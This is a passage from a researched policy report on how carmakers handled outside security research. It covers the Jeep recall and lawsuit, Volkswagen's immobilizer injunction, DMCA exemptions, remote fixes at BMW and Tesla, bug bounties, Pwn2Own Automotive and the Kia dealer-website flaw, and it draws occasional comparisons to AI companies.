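Four owners and lessees, led by Brian Flynn of Illinois, sued Fiat Chrysler and Harman shortly after the Wired article. They said they had overpaid for their cars because they had not known about the weakness, by thousands of dollars according to Bloomberg Law's *Fiat Chrysler Beats Drivers' Appeal in Jeep-Hacking Class Action* (2022). They did not allege that anyone had hacked their cars. They also argued that new software could not fix the problem because it lay in how the company had designed and installed the radio.

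At first the suit went well for the plaintiffs. Chief Judge Reagan (2018), in *Flynn et al v. FCA US LLC et al*, dismissed Flynn's fraud claims, partly because Flynn could not identify an advertisement that had misled him. But he found enough evidence for a trial on whether the cars were defective and whether the recall had fixed them. He also found some evidence that the company knew of the allegedly risky installation when it sold the cars. He allowed class actions in three states, covering 220,000 drivers, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Theoretical Injury Won't Hack It*. In January 2019 the Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' appeal, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2019) thought the case might be one of the first about hackable cars to reach trial.

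In March 2020 a new judge, Staci Yandle, dismissed the owners' lawsuit for lack of standing, the rule that people who sue in federal court must have suffered a real injury. A federal appeals court agreed in July 2022. According to Justia's *Flynn v. FCA US LLC* (2022), the owners could rely on allegations at the start of the case, but after years of gathering evidence they had to prove that they had overpaid, and they had not. The appeals court also corrected the dismissal, changing it from a final judgment against the owners to a finding that the court had no jurisdiction, according to the Chicago Daily Law Bulletin (2022).

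An earlier suit against Toyota, Ford and GM over the risk of hacking had also failed, so US owners have had little success in court when nobody has attacked their cars. Seven years of litigation is expensive for a company even when it wins, but such suits are a weaker threat than a recall. The outcome also left unsettled whether the Jeep's flaw was legally a defect. Fiat Chrysler had denied that it was, NHTSA had obtained a recall without having to prove it, and the courts dismissed the case before deciding.

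### Publicity or regulatory power

FCA released the software update on July 16, five days before the Wired article and before NHTSA had asked for anything. IndustryWeek's *Wired Article Prompts Voluntary Recall of 1.4 Million FCA Vehicles* (2015) credited the magazine with the recall, but the article can't explain the earlier update. The most likely reason for the update's timing is the August conference, where the researchers would describe the attack to an audience of hackers whether or not owners had a fix. FCA had known the conference date since March. Harman, which had been improving the radio since 2014, may have just happened to finish the work in July, but that seems unlikely because FCA had already been putting the main fix into new cars for a year.

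Sprint's block looks more like a response to the article, since the successful test came the day after publication. But engineers may have been preparing it for weeks, and the company had its own reasons to want it in place before August.

The recall happened because NHTSA asked for it. Fiat Chrysler did not believe that the law required one and was already offering an update, so publicity alone would probably have led it only to promote that voluntary update more heavily. But NHTSA did not act first. The company emphasized, in a statement quoted by Design News, that it had "proactively opened a dialogue" with the agency, and the chronology supports this. NHTSA heard about the flaw on July 15 and got more technical detail on July 17, and the chronology shows no objection to a service bulletin. It asked for a recall only on July 21, the day the article appeared. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015)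 records that the agency had received the researchers' paper the day before. The paper may have convinced NHTSA's engineers, or the article may have alarmed its officials. The two came too close together to tell which, but either way Miller and Valasek's work prompted the request.

The Impala case supports this reading. NHTSA had the same recall power in 2010 but did not order a recall. It had no experts to judge the researchers' private report, and no article was about to appear. Recall power seems to have mattered once outsiders had made the danger hard to dismiss. In the Jeep case, it then turned an optional download into a campaign that reached nearly every car and left a public record of its progress.

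It is uncertain how far this applies to other carmakers, because Fiat Chrysler was in an unusually weak position that month. A company with a clean record might have refused the request and forced NHTSA to prove in court that a hackable car is defective. The quiet update of July 16 may be a more useful comparison for AI companies than the recall, because Fiat Chrysler appears to have released it because of a deadline, without any order from a regulator.

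## Volkswagen's injunction and the copyright exemption for car research

Fiat Chrysler apparently released an update because researchers had set a date to publish their findings. When Volkswagen faced a planned publication two years earlier, it went to court. In June 2013 the English High Court ordered three academics to omit the central part of a paper about a car immobilizer, and the paper did not appear until August 2015. In the United States, a copyright law made even reading a car's software legally risky. Carmakers opposed an exemption for researchers, and it took effect only after the Jeep recall.

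### The immobilizer paper

An immobilizer stops an engine from starting unless the right key is nearby. A chip in the key, called a transponder, proves its identity to the car by answering a coded challenge. Verdult, Garcia and Ege (2015), in *Dismantling Megamos Crypto*, examined a transponder that relied on a secret cipher and was used in many Audi, Fiat, Honda, Volkswagen and Volvo cars. Local police had told them that thieves were stealing cars in ways nobody could explain. The researchers found weaknesses in the cipher and in how carmakers had set up the chips, and they started several cars with a device that imitated the key. These weaknesses created a risk of theft rather than loss of control on the road, and an attacker had to get close to both the car and its key, as a parking attendant might.

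According to the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, the French firm Thales devised the chip's cipher in the mid-1990s and licensed it to EM Microelectronic, a Swiss chip maker. EM sold chips to Delphi, which built the immobilizers and sold them to Volkswagen and other carmakers. The researchers told EM about the flaw in November 2012, nine months before they planned to present it at a conference in Washington; hardware makers customarily got six months' notice. EM reacted slowly, and Volkswagen learned of the paper only on May 23, 2013. Volkswagen could sue in England because one of the authors, Flavio Garcia, had moved to the University of Birmingham that February.

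Volkswagen argued that the cipher was confidential and that publishing it would help thieves steal millions of cars. Both sides accepted, for the purposes of the case, that people may take apart a product they have bought and use what they learn. But the researchers had worked out the cipher from the code of Tango Programmer, a Bulgarian company's tool for making replacement keys, which they had bought for €1,000. They had not taken apart the chip itself, and the court heard that doing so would have cost about €50,000.

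The case therefore depended on how the Bulgarian company had obtained the cipher. It might have sliced open a chip and studied it under a microscope, or used stolen information, but there was no evidence either way. Mr Justice Birss held that the program's origin was "murky" and that the researchers had been reckless about it. The legal commentary *Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft v Garcia* (2013) explains that, because free speech was at stake, judges should be very slow to grant a temporary injunction unless the claimant will probably win at trial. Birss thought that Volkswagen or Thales, which he added to the case, probably would, though he called their case "not even a very strong one" in a passage quoted by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group. He valued academic free speech highly but gave more weight to the security of the cars.

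The order allowed the researchers to publish the paper without the cipher. They withdrew it instead, and Roel Verdult's talk at the conference left out the technical core.

Birss harshly criticized "responsible disclosure", an older name for coordinated disclosure, as a way for the researchers to justify what they had already decided to do. Robert Carolina and Kenneth Paterson of Royal Holloway, University of London, replied that he had misunderstood the practice. Researchers set a publication date at the start so that a company cannot delay forever, and the judge had treated their refusal to move the date as irresponsible.

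The injunction also protected a cipher that anybody with €1,000 could already extract from the Bulgarian program. Ross Anderson, a security professor at Cambridge, objected that criminals could carry on as before while honest people would not know what was wrong. *Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft v Garcia* answers that Volkswagen and Thales knew about the weakness and could fix it, which is a good answer only if they used the time the injunction gave them to do so.

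There is little sign that carmakers did much for cars already sold. The paper came out after negotiations with Volkswagen, with one sentence removed. In the published version, Verdult and colleagues wrote that they understood the industry had acted against the weaknesses caused by poor setup. The cipher itself needed a redesign, and they estimated that a better chip would cost at most a dollar more. The Next Web (2015) complained that the problem had gone unfixed, which was presumably true of older cars, since fixing them would have meant replacing parts.

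Volkswagen was in a harder position than Fiat Chrysler. It had less than three months' notice, and it could not repair a chip with a software download. But it could stop publication through the courts, which it might not have been able to do in another country. Two of the immobilizer paper's authors worked at Radboud University, and in 2008 a Dutch judge had refused to stop researchers there from publishing flaws in a chip used in public transport cards. Communications of the ACM doubted that Volkswagen would have won in the Netherlands, and EFF thought that an American court would have refused the injunction too. A disclosure deadline puts pressure on a company only if the finder is legally free to publish once the deadline passes.

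### How section 1201 works

American researchers faced legal trouble at an earlier stage, when they tried to get at the software. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids people to bypass a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as software, unless the copyright owner agrees. A carmaker that locks the software in a brake controller can therefore invoke the ban against the car's owner, even if the owner doesn't intend to pirate the software.

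*Comment of Electronic Frontier Foundation* (Walsh, McSherry and Stoltz, 2015) describes how carmakers lock the code in car computers. Some computers release their code only to a device that answers a challenge correctly. Others encrypt the code, and some makers disable the circuit-board connectors that an engineer could use to read the memory.

Congress wrote a narrow exception for security testing into the law. The tester needs permission from the computer's owner or operator and must not break any other law. A court also has to consider whether the tester used the results solely to make the owner's or operator's systems safer, or shared them directly with the developer. Walsh and colleagues pointed out that researchers usually publish their results. They added that a car owner's permission might not be enough if the flaw also involved a wider network. In 2006 and 2010 the Librarian of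 Congress, who administers exemptions from the ban, had acknowledged doubts about how far the exception reached.

Two other built-in exceptions were no more useful to car researchers. One covers reverse engineering, but only if the sole purpose is to make programs work together. The other covers research on encryption and requires a good-faith effort to get permission first. According to Walsh and colleagues, researchers seldom ask because a company that expects bad news may refuse and then watch them more closely.

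Every three years the Librarian can lift the ban for particular classes of works. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2015) sets out the procedure. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the office, takes evidence, consults the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), and recommends a decision. People who want an exemption must show that the ban is hindering lawful uses of the works, or is likely to in the next three years. An exemption lasts three years, after which its supporters have to make their case again.

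The Librarian of Congress cannot lift a separate ban on supplying tools for breaking digital locks. A researcher with an exemption may break the lock on a car's computer but can still get into legal trouble for selling other people the tools to do it.

### The argument over car software

EFF filed its case for a vehicle exemption in February 2015. Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek supplied supporting statements while they were still reporting the Jeep's flaws to Fiat Chrysler. Miller wrote that every system he had examined was vulnerable to some serious attack.

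Walsh and colleagues argued that outsiders find dangerous flaws that carmakers miss or deny. Their most serious example was a Toyota that accelerated out of control and killed someone. Toyota denied that its software was at fault until outside experts analyzed the code, and in 2013 a jury found the company liable. The case shows the value of outside analysis, but it is poor evidence against section 1201, because the experts got the code through the lawsuit and did not have to break a digital lock.

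The filing had more direct evidence that the law deterred people. After a German group found a way to unlock BMWs wirelessly, its American counterpart told a reporter that some US researchers hesitated to report flaws because they feared prosecution. Walsh and colleagues also noted that Miller and Valasek had tried to read the software in 27 locked car computers and succeeded with only two. This helps EFF's case less than it seems to, because the locks themselves stopped the researchers, and an exemption would have left those locks in place.

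The Auto Alliance and Global Automakers, two trade associations, opposed the request, as did GM, the tractor maker John Deere and an association of parts suppliers. Opponents of the security exemptions argued that the built-in exceptions were enough and that manufacturers often gave researchers permission anyway. They warned that criminals could use published findings. If the Librarian granted an exemption, they wanted it to require researchers to tell the manufacturer first and allow time for a repair.

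At a hearing in May, GM's Harry Lightsey testified that there was no evidence that the law deterred research on cars. He worried that, with an exemption, GM would lose control over such research and the chance to fix flaws before they became widely known. GM had only just repaired the Impala flaw. The researchers who found it had not revealed the make, though no law required them to keep it secret. Their work supports Lightsey's claim that research was going on despite the law, but GM's slow repair undermines the case for a mandatory delay before disclosure.

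Researchers at the hearing replied that owners also have an interest in knowing that a product is dangerous, even before a repair exists. They said that universities could not let a company decide whether or when their staff published.

NTIA wanted a broad exemption for all kinds of software, but the Department of Transportation had significant reservations. It feared that researchers might not understand how their work could affect a car's safety, or how hard it could be to get a repair to owners. NHTSA, which is part of that department, had requested the Jeep recall in July after receiving a paper by two such researchers.

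### The emissions fraud

On September 18, 2015, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that Volkswagen, which had gone to court to keep a cipher secret, had secretly programmed diesel cars to recognize an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. EFF argued that the ban on breaking software locks could help companies conceal such wrongdoing. The Librarian granted the vehicle exemptions the following month, and SC Media's *LOC allows auto hacking, Congress reaction uncertain* credited the scandal with finally prompting regulators to act.

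Little evidence besides the timing suggests that the scandal led to the exemption. NTIA submitted its recommendation on the day of the EPA's announcement, so the scandal is unlikely to have shaped it. The Copyright Office's published reasons for the vehicle exemptions do not mention the fraud and rest on copyright arguments that EFF and others had been making since the winter. The first outside evidence against Volkswagen also came from researchers who measured the exhaust of cars on the road, which requires no access to software. The scandal probably made it harder to side with carmakers, but the exemption might well have passed without it.

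### What the Librarian granted

The security exemption of October 28, 2015 covered cars, other consumer devices, voting machines and some medical implants. It protected a researcher who met these conditions:

- The researcher had acquired the car lawfully.
- The sole purpose was good-faith security research.
- The work took place in a controlled environment designed to avoid harm.
- The researcher used the results primarily to improve security or safety, and not in a way that helped copyright infringement.
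- The work broke no other law, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

Carmakers had most wanted the exemption to require early notice to manufacturers. The Register supported early notice but did not require it, because opinions on how to regulate disclosure were too sharply divided. The research exemption also covered the whole vehicle, whereas a separate exemption for repair and modification excluded programs designed mainly for telematics and entertainment, the systems through which researchers had broken into the Impala and the Jeep.

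Car researchers could not use the three-year exemption for its first year. The Register of Copyrights said other agencies needed time to respond to the safety concern, and she chose twelve months as the shortest practical period. The exemption for voting machines, which raised no such concern, had no delay. EFF called the wait unjustified.

The decision still changed the official position. Communications of the ACM noted that the Copyright Office was now on record that the ban discouraged good-faith testing and that the built-in exception was too narrow. In December 2015 the office opened a wider review, its *Section 1201 Study* (2015). The 2017 report recommended that Congress broaden the permanent exception for security testing and proposed simpler renewal for exemptions that nobody seriously opposed.

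### The changes of 2018, 2021 and 2024

In 2018 the Librarian removed the list of eligible devices, so the exemption no longer depended on whether a product was a car or a consumer device. Researchers could also test a computer system or network they did not own if its owner or operator agreed. The Librarian dropped the word "controlled" from the condition about the test environment, because researchers had objected that it might rule out tests in realistic surroundings. They still had to design the work to avoid harm.

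The 2021 rule dropped the requirement that the research break no other law. Under the old wording, a researcher who violated an unrelated rule could lose the exemption and face a copyright claim as well. The change made the protection more predictable but did not extend it beyond copyright, since the new text states that the exemption is no defense under other laws.

In 2024 the Librarian renewed the security exemption and added one for vehicle owners and lessees who want to read and share their car's operating data. A request to exempt research on generative AI failed. Car researchers have had continuous protection since October 2016, but it depends on a review every three years, with the next due in 2027.

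### The risks that remain

An exemption from section 1201 does not protect researchers from computer-crime laws such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits accessing computers without authorization. A car's owner can authorize tests on the computers inside it, but not on the maker's servers. This is a large gap in legal protection for research on connected cars, because a flaw on a server can expose every car that relies on it. Lawfare argues that the act and its British equivalent often fail to distinguish malicious hackers from good-faith researchers.

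The US Justice Department reduced the criminal risk in May 2022, when it told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the act for good-faith security research. It defined such research in nearly the same words as the copyright exemption, but also covered online services. Finding a flaw to extort money from the owner does not qualify, even if the person calls it research. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer-crime specialists before they charge anyone under the act.

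The policy would have been more valuable as a law. The department can withdraw it, and it does not bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing under the same act. *Above the Parapets*, a post on the blog of disclose.io, which promotes legal protection for researchers, describes a 2026 study by Sunoo Park and Daniel Thomas on researchers' experiences of legal risk. According to the post, the study found that overbroad anti-hacking law still discourages good-faith work. The policy has therefore not removed researchers' fear of legal action, though a study of their experiences cannot measure how much research has been lost.

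Contracts are another obstacle. Walsh and colleagues collected terms from several carmakers. Ford's license for its Sync media system barred owners from reverse engineering the software except where the law expressly allowed it. Mercedes-Benz's terms for its mbrace service gave users no right to modify the software. EFF argued that car buyers should count as owning their copy of the car's software whatever the license says, but the exemption did not settle that question or cancel the contracts.

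Carmakers can also still sue under trade-secret law, the nearest American equivalent of the claim in the immobilizer case. EFF considered it the weakest legal tool against security research in the United States, but even a weak claim can be expensive to defend against. The exemption has no effect in foreign courts.

### Did the exemption make carmakers act?

The exemption cannot have caused the Jeep recall, which came three months before the Librarian granted it and fifteen months before car researchers could use it. GM repaired the Impala even earlier. Both companies also invited reports from researchers before the exemption took effect. GM opened a reporting program in January 2016 that paid no rewards, and Fiat Chrysler opened its bug bounty that July. Perhaps they wanted to set their own terms for researchers while they could still use copyright law to refuse permission, but the Jeep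 hack is a simpler explanation.

The research behind those cases also did not require the exemption. Walsh and colleagues noted that the Impala team had to get past a challenge-and-response lock to extract the code from some of the car's computers. The team did this without an exemption, and GM did not sue. Interest in the subject also extended beyond universities. Craig Smith, who wrote a car-hacking handbook, told the Copyright Office that people had downloaded it 300,000 times in two weeks.

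But the best-known researchers are a poor sample for judging whether the law deterred anyone. The Impala team had the backing of two universities, and the US military's research agency had funded Miller and Valasek's earlier work. EFF had argued that legal uncertainty affected individuals without such backing most. If it was right, the exemption would have helped mainly people who had avoided car research or kept their findings to themselves, and nobody has counted them.

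The immobilizer case is better evidence that legal protection matters, because the researchers had finished their work, given notice and were about to publish when the court stopped them. Protection would have let them publish in August 2013 instead of two years later, though it would not have made Volkswagen replace the chips.

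## Remote updates and bug bounties at Tesla, BMW, GM and Fiat Chrysler

A carmaker can act on an outside finding much more cheaply if it can change its cars' software or settings remotely. Volkswagen could not replace its immobilizer chips that way, and Fiat Chrysler had to mail out USB drives. BMW made a remote change to about 2.2 million cars in January 2015, and in September 2016 Tesla responded to a Chinese research team's report within ten days. In the same period, Tesla, GM and Fiat Chrysler opened programs for outside reports. These programs brought in many reports, but they mostly came after carmakers had already improved how they handled serious flaws.

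### BMW switches on encryption

The German motorists' association ADAC examined BMW's ConnectedDrive system to find out what data the cars sent BMW when they needed servicing, because it worried that independent garages were at a disadvantage. ADAC was not looking for security flaws, but the expert it hired found that, after some preparation, an outsider could unlock a car by mobile phone within minutes and leave no trace. ADAC's *BMW Connected Drive security loopholes* (2015) adds that outsiders could track a car's position, read private emails and change the stored emergency numbers. BMW said 2.2 million BMWs, Minis and Rolls-Royces were vulnerable, the oldest built in March 2010.

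A BMW spokesman said in CIO's *BMW cars found vulnerable in Connected Drive hack* that the testers had managed to "mimic the BMW server". BMW fixed this by using HTTPS for the connection, which encrypts the data and lets the car check that it is talking to BMW. According to BMW Group (2015), ConnectedDrive already used HTTPS for some functions. BMW therefore only had to change a configuration, which each car received the next time it connected.

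ADAC discovered the flaw in 2014, as Information Security News reported, and BMW began building cars without it on December 9 of that year. ADAC held back its findings until January 30, 2015, the day before BMW expected to finish fixing most of the older cars. BMW called its response rapid, which is hard to judge without knowing when ADAC first reported the flaw. But owners of older cars waited about seven weeks longer than buyers of new ones for the fix, which was a change of settings. The spokesman told CIO that American owners' cars would start to receive it only the following week, after the flaw had become public.

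ADAC called this the first "digital recall". GM had quietly begun its remote repair of the Impala flaw two months earlier, so BMW's was probably just the first the public heard about. BMW's repair also lacked some useful features of a legal recall. The company's announcement didn't say how many cars had been repaired, and owners could not see whether their own car had the new setting. BMW could not reach cars that had been parked underground or had a disconnected battery, so ADAC told their owners to call a hotline.

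BMW said that nobody could have reached the functions that affect driving, and ADAC had not suggested otherwise. The company acted on a risk of theft and spying, without a frightening video of a car in a ditch. ADAC was ready to publish, which put some pressure on BMW, but the fix was so cheap that the company may have needed very little.

### Tesla's ten days

Tesla could already send new software to its cars when two researchers, Rogers and Mahaffey, presented flaws in the Model S at DEF CON in August 2015. According to Teslarati's *Details Behind Tesla Model S Hack*, the company promised an update for every car by that Thursday. Its chief technology officer, J. B. Straubel, came to the talk to thank them.

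A year later, Keen Security Lab, a research group at the Chinese internet company Tencent, took remote control of an unmodified Model S, both parked and moving. Their video showed them applying the brakes. Electrek's *Tesla releases more details on the Chinese hack and the subsequent fix* describes how the team used a fake Wi-Fi hotspot to send the car's browser to a malicious page. They then exploited a flaw in the operating system and replaced the software on the gateway, the computer that separates the touchscreen from the brakes and other controls.

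Tesla sent out an update ten days after receiving Keen Security Lab's report of the flaws, according to *Free-Fall* (Nie, Liu and Du, 2017). Keen announced its work on September 19 in *Car Hacking Research* (2016). By the next day Tesla was saying that it had fixed the flaws remotely (Fortune, 2016), so Keen must have reported them by about September 10.

Tesla also restricted what the browser could read and run, so that an attacker who took it over would gain less. It patched the old Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and later replaced it with a newer version that made such attacks harder. The most important change was code signing, which means the gateway now checks new software for a digital signature that only Tesla can produce. Keen had been able to load altered software through the car's own update procedure because an outsider could pass its checks. A carmaker that adds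 remote updates without strong signatures gives attackers another way to change the car.

Straubel said that Tesla had been working on code signing for months and that Keen's report made the company release it sooner. The ten days therefore show how fast Tesla could finish and ship a protection it had already started to build. Josh Corman of I Am the Cavalry, a group that campaigns for safer connected products, thought larger carmakers resisted code signing partly because they had less control than Tesla over suppliers, dealers and independent mechanics (Help Net Security, *Tesla introduces code signing to harden their cars’ security*).

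Keen Security Lab's *New Car Hacking Research* (2017) reported that the team had bypassed the new code signing and could control several of the car's computers at once. Tesla sent out another update to fix the flaws in July 2017, before Keen published. According to Electrek, Tesla described the risk to customers as very low and knew of no one affected by such an attack. By attacking the car again, Keen tested Tesla's earlier fix, a step that CERT/CC assigns to the finder.

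### What a remote update saves

Repairs that depend on owners take time, as the Jeep recall showed. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V274* (2026) covers a GM recall for engine failure. Owners began to receive notices in June 2025, and seven months later GM had remedied 397,386 of 597,571 vehicles, about two-thirds. Fixing an engine takes more work than updating software, but GM also had to wait for owners to bring in their cars.

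A carmaker that can update cars remotely still has to write and test the fix, but sending it to a million cars costs little more than sending it to a thousand. The company therefore has less to lose by accepting that a researcher is right. Fiat Chrysler, facing 1.4 million repairs, argued about whether the Jeep had a defect. Tesla confirmed Keen's findings and thanked the team.

The saving from remote updates does not guarantee that a carmaker will act quickly, as GM's long delay over the OnStar flaw showed. Owners may also have to make sure they have installed the latest version, as Keen urged Tesla drivers to do.

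### Three ways to invite reports

Tesla, GM and Fiat Chrysler each used an outside platform to handle reports. GM chose HackerOne, and the other two chose Bugcrowd.

| | Tesla | GM | Fiat Chrysler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | June 2015 | January 2016 | July 2016 |
| Rewards at first | $25 to $1,000 | None | $150 to $1,500 |
| Scope at first | Some of its websites | Any product or service | Accounts differ |
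| When finders may publish | After a "reasonable time" | After GM confirms a fix | With explicit permission |

SecurityWeek reported that Tesla's bug bounty started in June 2015, although Fortune's *Tesla Offers Cybersecurity Experts a Bug Hunting Reward* (2019) dates it to 2014. Tesla raised the maximum reward to $10,000 in August 2015, shortly after the Model S talk, and later to $15,000, when it also added its energy products, according to Teslarati. In *Cracking my windshield and earning $10,000 on the Tesla Bug Bounty Program* (2019), Curry described buying a Model 3 and starting with the feature that lets owners name their car.

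Researchers worried that experimenting on a $40,000 car could void the warranty, get them sued or leave the car unable to start. In September 2018 Tesla promised to help with all three problems. Bugcrowd's founder, Casey Ellis, called this "a massive step forward" in CyberScoop's *Tesla offers ‘goodwill’ to security researchers hacking its cars*, though his company ran Tesla's bounty and had an interest in its success.

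Tesla's current terms, set out in *Product Security*, require researchers to get approval in advance and register their car. Tesla then treats their access to that car as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It also promises not to sue them under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act for bypassing software locks, provided they do not go on to access other code. Experiments do not void the warranty, but Tesla will not pay for towing or for any damage they cause. It will try to restore faulty software, though it may limit how many times it does so. Researchers must report a flaw within seven days if it affects anything beyond their own car.

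These promises cover the laws that had worried American car researchers most, but only for people Tesla has approved and only for certain systems, such as the touchscreen software, the gateway and computers Tesla developed itself. *Tesla Rewards Security Researchers With Root SSH Access*, a blog post by the car accessory seller BASENOR, also describes terms updated in October 2025 that let someone who finds and reports a new way to take full control of the touchscreen computer keep that level of access for further research.

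### GM's demand for silence

GM's vulnerability disclosure program offered no rewards when it began. According to SecurityWeek's *General Motors Launches Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, GM set no list of eligible products and promised not to sue researchers who followed its rules. New America's *Squashing Car Bugs* (2016) called it "a bounty program without a bounty". Valasek was less harsh. He was unimpressed by the missing reward but thought it "great" that GM could take a report and get a fix out, according to Threatpost.

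By March 2018 more than 500 researchers had taken part in GM's program anyway and had found over 700 flaws, according to Gizmodo's *General Motors Is Expanding Its Bug Bounty Program*. HackerOne's *General Motors Celebrates Long-Term Success With Hackers* reports that more than 700 were resolved. Neither article breaks the flaws down by severity, and the program covered websites and suppliers as well as vehicles, so the total does not show how many dangerous car flaws GM fixed.

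In August 2018 GM started paying bug bounties, but only to ten researchers picked from the earlier participants (GM Authority, 2018). A newcomer who reported a serious finding still received nothing. GM's Jeff Massimilla explained in Mobility Engineering Technology's *WCX 2019* (2019) that the company paid researchers whose skills it already knew. GM planned to bring the ten to its own laboratory, which addressed the complaint that few researchers can afford a car to take apart.

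The more troubling condition was that, from the start, GM forbade researchers to reveal a flaw before it was fixed, or at all if nobody could say when the fix would be complete. Help Net Security's *General Motors invites hackers to report security flaws in their cars* defended the rule because GM depends on suppliers that may be unable to repair their parts quickly. GM's trouble with the Impala's radio supplier showed that this concern is real. But a company waiting on a slow supplier could benefit from a deadline, and this rule lets GM extend the silence by not finishing the fix.

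GM's policy dated October 28, 2025 still included the rule. By then GM had strengthened its legal promises. It treats research within the rules as authorized and will confirm this if a third party sues, but a researcher who publishes early loses that protection. In 2026 GM still directed researchers to its public program on HackerOne.

### Fiat Chrysler's $1,500

Fiat Chrysler opened its bug bounty a year after the Jeep recall. FCA US (2016) claimed to be the first full-line carmaker to pay for reports of security flaws. Its security manager, Titus Melnyk, said that publicizing flaws only to win "headlines or fame" did little for customers. The company reserved the right to decide whether to publish findings, and Bugcrowd required finders to get explicit permission before publishing their own.

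If Miller and Valasek had accepted that condition in 2014, they could not have announced their August talks without the company's consent. That would have removed the deadline that apparently produced the July update. Melnyk's objection to publicity is easier to accept from a company that acts promptly on private reports, and Fiat Chrysler had not done that with the Jeep.

Critics also thought the rewards were too low. New America said $1,500 was at the low end of rewards for complex systems and noted that Miller, among others, had pointed out how expensive car research is. Although $1,500 would not cover the cost of a Jeep, the company said it wanted to reward researchers for their time and effort.

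The program may have been limited in scope as well as pay. Bugcrowd described it as focused on connected vehicles, the systems inside them and related services. But *FCA and Automakers Turn to Hackers for Help*, an article from the warranty seller Endurance, reported that Fiat Chrysler was paying only for flaws in its Uconnect website and its two phone apps. If the article is right, the program would have paid nothing for the Jeep flaw, which was in the car's radio.

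### Pwn2Own Automotive

Prizes at the Pwn2Own hacking contests are far larger than any of these bounties. The Zero Day Initiative runs the contests. It is a program of the security company Trend Micro that buys details of security flaws from researchers and reports them to the products' makers. Tesla provided a Model 3 as a target at the 2019 contest in Vancouver. A separate automotive contest has taken place in Tokyo every January since 2024.

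Under Zero Day Initiative's rules for the 2026 contest, contestants got three ten-minute attempts against fully updated equipment. They had to use flaws unknown to the maker and the organizers, and the organizers could cut the prize if a flaw turned out to be known. Winners handed over a working attack and a written explanation, which the organizers passed to the maker. Tesla was the only carmaker whose vehicle systems were targets, and contestants attacked them on a workbench instead of in a moving car. The other targets included replacement radios, operating systems and electric car chargers.

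| Contest | New flaws | Prize money | Average per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 49 | $1,323,750 | about $27,000 |
| 2025 | 49 | $886,250 | about $18,100 |
| 2026 | 76 | $1,047,000 | about $13,800 |

The totals come from the Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Automotive 2024 Day Three Results* (2024) and *Pwn2Own Automotive 2025 Day Three and Final Results* (2025), and from Childs's *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* (2026). The falling average does not mean cars became easier to hack, since prizes depend on the target and many winning entries attacked radios and chargers. The largest prize offered in 2026 was $500,000 for taking complete control of Tesla's Autopilot computer remotely. Nobody won it, since it carried 50 points and the overall winners finished with 28.

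The contest also has a deadline, which GM's program lacks. Makers had 90 days to fix the flaws from the 2025 contest before the organizers published them, according to Security Affairs' *Participants in the Pwn2Own Automotive 2025 earned $886,250* (2025). Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy* generally allows 120 days, with rare extensions. If a maker refuses to fix a flaw, the organizers publish it with advice on how users can protect themselves. They used to allow 180 days, and Zero Day Initiative's *New Disclosure Timelines for Bugs from Faulty Patches* credits the shorter period with helping to speed up repairs. The organizers are assessing their own policy, but their account fits what happened with the Jeep.

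A clear report, a working channel and a publication deadline don't guarantee a repair, however. The organizers reported a flaw in an Alpine car radio to its maker on February 1, 2024. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Alpine Halo9 Missing Authentication Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2024) records that Alpine assessed the risk under an industry standard, classified it as "Sharing the Risk" and decided not to issue a fix. The organizers published the flaw on June 21, 141 days after reporting it. At the next contest, a researcher broke into another Alpine model using a flaw from the year before that Alpine had also chosen not to fix, according to VicOne's *Pwn2Own Automotive 2025* (2025).

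### Whether bounties improved the handling of reports

The dates suggest that carmakers learned to handle serious findings before they offered to pay for them. GM already had a security team and had fixed the OwnStar flaw when it opened its reporting program. Massimilla told Korosec (2016) that no single event had prompted the program and that it grew out of the company's maturing security work. He had reason to deny that researchers had embarrassed GM into it, but the order of events supports his account. Fiat Chrysler opened its bounty after the recall. When Tesla repaired the Model S, its initial bounty covered only websites, and it introduced the $10,000 maximum later.

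Money also doesn't seem to explain the most important reports. ADAC commissioned its own study of BMW's cars. Straubel confirmed that Tesla would pay Keen a reward, but at most $10,000, which can hardly have been the main motive for a team that worked for a large internet company and had spent several months on the research. A company can open a bounty at little risk if it already has engineers to read reports and a way to send out fixes, but a company with neither would collect a backlog of known flaws. A bounty may therefore be a sign that a company is already prepared for outside findings, and the same caution applies to AI companies' bounties.

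The programs brought in flaws that carmakers would otherwise have missed. In early 2018 a researcher told GM about a way around the data limits on its OnStar Wi-Fi hotspots. GM's product security chief, Kevin Tierney, said the company probably would not have tested for it. GM and its telecommunications partners fixed the flaw within a few days without touching the cars. GM did not pay the researcher or anyone else in the program at the time.

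## The Kia and Subaru flaws and the UN cybersecurity rule

By the end of 2016, Tesla, GM and Fiat Chrysler had opened programs for outsiders to report security flaws. Later cases give some idea of whether the practice lasted and spread to other carmakers. In 2024, researchers found they could track and unlock most late-model Kias and Subarus through dealer and employee websites. Subaru fixed its flaw in 16 hours, while Kia took about nine weeks. By then, Europe required carmakers to prepare for such reports before they could sell a new model, while the United States relied on voluntary guidance and recalls.

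### Kia's dealer website

Around 2022, Sam Curry, who had earlier earned $10,000 from Tesla's bug bounty, and several other hackers looked for flaws at more than a dozen car companies. *Hacking Kia* estimates that the flaws they found would have let attackers locate, unlock and start 15.5 million vehicles. In 2024, Curry and four colleagues went back to some of the larger companies, beginning with Kia.

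Kia's dealers used a website to link a newly sold car to its buyer's account. The researchers copied the request that creates an ordinary owner's account and sent it to the dealers' site, which accepted them as a dealer. They could then look up any car by its identification number and see the owner's name, phone number and email address. Two more requests demoted the owner's account and made the attacker the main account holder, and the owner got no notice. An outside service converts license plates into identification numbers, so an attacker needed only the plate and about 30 seconds.

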